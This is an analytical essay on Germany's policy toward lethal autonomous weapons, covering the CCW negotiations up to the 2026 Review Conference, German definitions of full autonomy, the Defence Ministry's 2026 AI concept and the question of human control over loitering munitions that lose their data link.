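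In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, including Germany and France, which considered the text good enough to negotiate on (*Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). By then Johann Wadephul (CDU) had replaced Baerbock as foreign minister. The British organisation Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that 14 NATO members had joined the statement but the United Kingdom had not.

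Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) repeated the call in a working paper of 26 November 2025 on behalf of 44 states, again including Germany. They praised the text for following the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of others. They said they were ready for "negotiations within the CCW" on an instrument.

This was the strongest commitment Germany had yet made on procedure. In 2018, when Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate, Germany had backed only a declaration. The signatories were less explicit about whether the result should be legally binding. They wrote that the text takes the CCW's existing protocols into account, which suggests binding law, but they used the neutral word "instrument" throughout. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)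 notes that some states behind the call to negotiate had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument.

By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations on the text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

### The diluted report and the Review Conference of 2026

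The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and agreed on a report early the next morning. Russia and the United States had pressed for softer wording through the night. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026) reports that the text lost its references to ethical standards and human rights, a requirement that a person check AI-generated targets, and guidance on when a weapon needs a new legal review, such as after a software update.

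These cuts weakened the most important part of Germany's proposal, because testing, legal review and human judgement were the main duties it wanted to attach to partially autonomous weapons. No single state could block the General Assembly, by contrast, so it had been able to affirm in 2023 and 2024 that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

Fersen emphasises that Germany did not object to the report, but neither did Austria, Brazil and other supporters of a treaty. An objection would have left the Review Conference without an agreed text, so Germany's silence shows that it preferred a weak report to none.

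The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate, which Germany did not sponsor. As the conference opened, Germany and France still supported the two-tier model and wanted to forbid only weapons "completely outside human control", according to *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen 2026, Tagesspiegel). Germany's position on which weapons to forbid had hardly changed since 2021.

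The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. It had majority support early in the week, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Around 2 a.m. the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia still refused. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

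The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal force remains open, and a later CCW meeting would have to decide by consensus whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The newspaper taz called the outcome a minimal consensus (*Regeln für Killerroboter*, 2026). The words deleted from the mandate included its only reference to the two tiers. Løvold's account of the final night does not mention Germany, either among the states that weakened the text or among those that resisted.

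Germany had chosen the CCW to keep the military powers involved, and in that limited sense it succeeded. In 2017 Russia and the United States refused even to discuss a political declaration. Nine years later they agreed to work on an instrument, but only after the other states had removed nearly everything that might have constrained them, and both kept their veto. Minor's prediction about consensus has held up much better than Germany's hope in 2024 that consensus was within reach.

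A treaty among willing states would not have bound Russia or the United States either. Staying in the CCW mainly lost time, and the talks produced a draft that, before the final cuts, 70 parties considered ready for negotiation. Those states could take the draft to another forum, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did with theirs. According to Fersen, 163 states backed a call in the General Assembly in the autumn of 2026 for an agreement from Geneva, while Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it. Løvold thinks that states serious about legal rules now have no choice but to leave the CCW. Germany has not promised to join them, since the call it joined in 2025 was for negotiations within the convention.

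## What Germany means by human control and which weapons it allows

Germany wants to ban only fully autonomous weapons, so the scope of its ban depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. If it means that a weapon picks and attacks a target by itself, the ban covers some weapons that armies already own. If the weapon must also learn, or act without any human influence, the ban covers few weapons or none, and a government could support it without giving up anything it plans to buy.

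### How Germany defines full autonomy

Germany at first set a very high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. In April 2018 it told the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that such a weapon had to be able to learn and develop "self-awareness". No weapon could do this, and no army was asking for one that could. The physicist Jürgen Altmann objected that this working definition was too narrow to cover real weapons.

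The current definition no longer mentions self-awareness. It appears in a footnote to BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the Defence Ministry's concept for the use of AI, and the ministry agreed it with the Foreign Office. A lethal autonomous weapon has to meet three conditions:

- Its main purpose is to use lethal force solely against persons.
- It perceives its surroundings and its own internal state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it.
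- It does all this without any human influence or control.

A drone built to destroy tanks does not meet the first condition, although it would also kill the crew. A drone whose software stays the same after delivery does not meet the second, because it does not learn from its attacks. The third is hard for any weapon to meet, because a person who tells a drone what kinds of target to look for arguably influences what it does. Altmann's objection therefore still applies to the new wording.

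In a statement to the Bundestag, Sauer recommended a simpler test, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it goes through the whole targeting process without human control, from finding a target to assessing the result. He called this functional definition established, partly because the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross use it. The Bundestag research service's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) describes the prevailing view in similar terms. The tank-hunting drone could meet both definitions, but not the ministry's.

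Germany avoids the functional definition partly to protect its air defences. It could instead call them autonomous and exempt them from the ban. This would at least make clear which weapons it wants to keep.

### Years without a national policy

In 2018 General Ludwig Leinhos, who led the Bundeswehr's cyber command, said that Germany would not procure autonomous weapons. Under the definition of such weapons that Germany presented in Geneva that year, this ruled out nothing that a manufacturer could have offered.

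Researchers at SWP repeatedly asked for more precision. In *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, the German edition of their study, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) saw a need for German action at several levels. When the pandemic interrupted the GGE, SWP (2021) advised the government to use the break to work out how to put human control into practice, both at home and in the CCW, NATO and the EU. By then, Germany had joined Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states in a paper demanding that the groundwork for human control be part of a weapon's development. But it had no national rules on how its own developers should do this, and SWP was still criticising the lack of a national policy in 2022.

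Anja Dahlmann took the criticism to the Bundestag in May 2023, saying that national guidance amounted to little more than two sentences in the coalition agreement. Arms projects with German participation already included autonomous functions, she added, and the government had largely left matters to the companies (Dahlmann 2023). She argued that human control depends on a weapon's design and on the instructions for its use. Rules that address only the soldier come too late, because the choice of training data and the layout of the operator's screen determine what a soldier can later notice and stop.

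In a paper for KAS, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats, Sauer also found no binding official strategy on autonomy in weapons. He mentioned only a few papers from bodies under the Defence Ministry, such as the army's development office.

The division of labour between the ministries probably contributed to the gap, since the Defence Ministry had more reason than the Foreign Office to keep its options open. There is little public evidence of an open dispute between them. In early 2026, far-right AfD members of the Bundestag asked how the two ministries stayed consistent when Germany argued for bans in Geneva and helped develop technical standards for autonomous systems in NATO. The government replied on 1 April that the responsible units work closely together, but did not explain who decides if they disagree (Bundesregierung, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz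 von KI-Technologie*, 2026).

### What the government told parliament in 2026

The same reply sorts weapons into three categories. The government still wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and to regulate weapons with autonomous functions under human control. It announced nothing for weapons with automated functions, which presumably remain subject only to existing law.

These categories do not match the ministry's footnote, although the two documents appeared within days of each other. In its reply, the government did not limit fully autonomous weapons to those that learn or target people. A tank-hunting drone beyond human control would fall under the ban the government described to parliament, but it would not be a lethal autonomous weapon under the definition the two ministries had agreed. The reply also does not define where automated functions end and autonomous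 ones begin.

The government said that introducing AI-supported weapons was necessary for the future and defence capability of the armed forces. This gives Germany a stronger interest in defining fully autonomous weapons narrowly, though it is compatible with banning them. Some of the government's other answers were evasive. When asked who is responsible under international law if a software error makes an autonomous system attack civilians, it replied that it could only assess individual cases. On best practices for regulating autonomous weapons, it referred to its answers from 2024 (Drucksache 20/11452), which suggests that it still stood by them.

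### The Defence Ministry's AI concept

The Defence Ministry's AI concept took effect on 9 April 2026. It is the closest thing Germany has to the national policy that Dahlmann had asked for, but it covers AI in general, including staff work and personnel management, and its criteria for human control take up only about a page. The public version is based largely on a classified one, so the armed forces may have more detailed, unpublished rules.

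BMVg lists the criteria by which Germany and France consider human judgement and control sufficient. Most of them repeat the Franco-German outline of 2021. People must, among other things, have suitable training, understand, test and legally review the weapon, set a precise frame for each mission, and answer for its use within a responsible chain of command. The list leaves out the outline's communication link, off switch and human approval for substantial changes to a mission. These are odd omissions from a list of what control requires, but the words "among other things" leave room for them, so the ministry has not necessarily given them up. The research service of the Deutscher Bundestag discusses five criteria from the international debate, two of which concern the ability to intervene.

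In a passage on ethics, the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but that not every use of a weapon requires this. The amount of interaction needed depends on the situation, and may be lower in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

This distinction makes sense. A soldier who has two seconds to approve an attack and always presses the button interacts with the weapon but hardly controls it. A commander who knows the weapon well and confines it to an empty stretch of sea may control it better without any further interaction. But the ministry sets no minimum level of control. It does not specify how large the area may be, how long the mission may last, or how many civilians must be nearby before a person has to confirm the target.

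The concept responds to part of Dahlmann's criticism because it covers the design stage. The ministry wants training data to be documented and systems to be tested by staff who did not develop them. High-risk systems must pass tests in which no failure is acceptable. However, the detailed regulation on managing AI risks was still to follow, and the ministry also instructs its staff to apply the requirements without substantially restricting or delaying the use of AI. The commitment to human control comes from the Paris Declaration of February 2025, which the ministry describes as a political obligation. Germany had proposed a political declaration of this kind to the CCW in 2017.

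### A drone that loses its data link

These rules became more important in practice in February 2026, when the Bundeswehr bought two types of loitering munition, drones that circle until they find a target and then destroy themselves in the attack. The two are Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus (hartpunkt, *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite*, 2026).

Suppose a soldier launches such a drone to look for enemy artillery in a defined area for half an hour. The soldier watches the video and confirms any target before the drone attacks. After ten minutes, the enemy jams the data link. What the drone does next depends on its design and settings.

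| After losing the link, the drone | Under the German categories | Under the functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| breaks off the mission | Under human control | Not fully autonomous |
| attacks a target that the soldier had already confirmed | Under human control; its functions may be autonomous or merely automated | Not fully autonomous |
| finds and attacks a target itself, within the limits set before launch | Probably under human control, so partially autonomous and allowed | Fully autonomous |
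| goes beyond those limits and chooses its own mission | Beyond human control, so fully autonomous and forbidden | Fully autonomous |

The third case is the difficult one. The soldier had the necessary training, set the area, time and type of target, and is responsible for the launch. This may be enough under the ministry's criteria. The ministry wants human interaction "whenever possible", and jamming makes this interaction impossible, so a commander could conclude that the drone may attack.

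But the ministry also writes that people keep control over critical decisions and that AI supports decisions without becoming an "autonomous decision-maker". Choosing which vehicle to destroy seems to be a critical decision. Arguably, the soldier made this decision in advance by ordering an attack on any artillery in the area. This argument is more convincing over an empty field than near a village, where civilian lorries may look like military ones and people may arrive after the launch. The ministry does not define critical decisions for weapons, so its concept supports both readings.

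Germany's categories also classify weapons, whereas a drone loses its link during a particular use. Neither the concept nor the reply to parliament settles whether a drone can be partially autonomous at launch and fully autonomous ten minutes later. If the category depends on the drone's design, Germany would have to check before buying it whether its software allows attacks without a link. If the category depends on how the drone is used, Germany could buy it and forbid commanders to enable that function. The second approach is more flexible, but a commander under pressure could enable the function anyway.

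Even the fourth case is less clear than it appears in the table. A drone that leaves its area because of a software fault is beyond human control, but nobody would call it a different kind of weapon for that reason. If the drone was built to attack artillery, it would still not meet the ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

### Weapons that fire without further human interaction

The concept attracted wider attention on 23 September 2026, when the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV reported that Germany would allow some uses of weapons without human interaction. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) drew on the concept, the ministry's answers to Eckert's questions and Germany's statements in Geneva.

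The ministry confirmed that weapons may act on their own under certain conditions. A spokeswoman said that the decision to use military force "remains with humans", but that the permissible degree of autonomy depends on the individual case. She said a ship's defence system, for example, could fight off approaching missiles, drones or attack boats by itself after a person has released it. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers.

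Defending a ship against missiles is a familiar case, since existing air defences already work in a similar way and civilians are seldom close to an incoming missile. Suppressive fire is more controversial because it targets places where people are, and the weapon might have to detect that an enemy wants to surrender or that civilians are sheltering nearby. A person would presumably have chosen the position beforehand, but the ministry declined to say which steps of an attack a human must always decide.

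Eckert contrasts this with a government answer from 2020, which he considers much clearer. The government told parliament that a human must decide, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such with its limits and conditions", and that the decision to use lethal force must stay with humans. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a commander who sets the limits of a mission and then releases the drone has arguably decided on its use "as such". The government had left this possibility open in 2020, although it did not draw attention to it.

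CORRECTIV also found that Germany had sought more latitude abroad by arguing in Geneva that permanent, direct human control is unnecessary. Germany was not abandoning an earlier demand, because its 2021 outline had not required permanent control either, but campaigners could fairly see the argument as a push to loosen the text under negotiation.

Fersen takes the opposite view and wants humans alone to retain control of the entire military chain of force. Taken literally, this would forbid even the ship's defence system, and such a ban would be hard to justify to a crew under missile attack.

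### Lawyers and politicians respond

Germany's tank brigade in Lithuania tested loitering munitions in November 2026. The Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes the test as the brigade's first two-sided exercise in Lithuania with such weapons. The research service completed its paper on 6 November. The paper became public during the test, and journalists drew opposite conclusions from it.

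Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, reported that about 100 of the drones were involved. He read the paper as casting doubt on their lawful use and on the government's promise of human control. The news report *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) also referred in its headline to concerns about the Bundeswehr's drones. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, replied that the paper is about autonomous weapons in general and the Bundeswehr's munitions seem comparatively unproblematic by its standards.

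Wiegold is right about the subject of the Deutscher Bundestag paper, which responds to a member of parliament's question about what humanitarian law requires of human control, not about whether the HX-2 is lawful. The paper states that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate international law. It expresses more doubt about letting them make decisions that must be made in the specific situation, especially complex legal judgements. This concern applies to a drone that selects targets after losing its link, so Monroy's worry is reasonable for that use.

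The government considers existing law sufficient guidance. It told parliament in November that armed unmanned systems must meet the same requirements under international and constitutional law as other weapons, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This is correct but not very helpful, since the dispute is about how much human control the law requires.

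The legal scholar Christian Marxsen writes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) that the notion of "relevant human control" still needs a sharper definition. He concludes that Germany should press hard for international regulation precisely because the Bundeswehr wants to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. The Social Democratic member of parliament Ralf Stegner responded to the ministry's concept in December by demanding clearer rules for the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026).

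### Does the concept depart from the position of 2024?

The concept mostly applies the earlier position. Germany's working paper of November 2024 did not promise that a person would approve every target, and the idea that a commander can exercise control by limiting a mission in advance goes back at least to the 2021 outline.

The ministry has nevertheless chosen the more permissive reading of Germany's ambiguous position. Before 2026, Germany could speak of human control and let listeners assume that a person would confirm each attack. It has now said that such confirmation is not always necessary and given suppressive fire as an example. Omitting the requirement for a data link and an off switch could be a bigger change, if the ministry did so on purpose. The orders for the HX-2 and the Virtus would be better evidence than the concept, because they have to specify whether the drones may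 attack a new target after losing contact.
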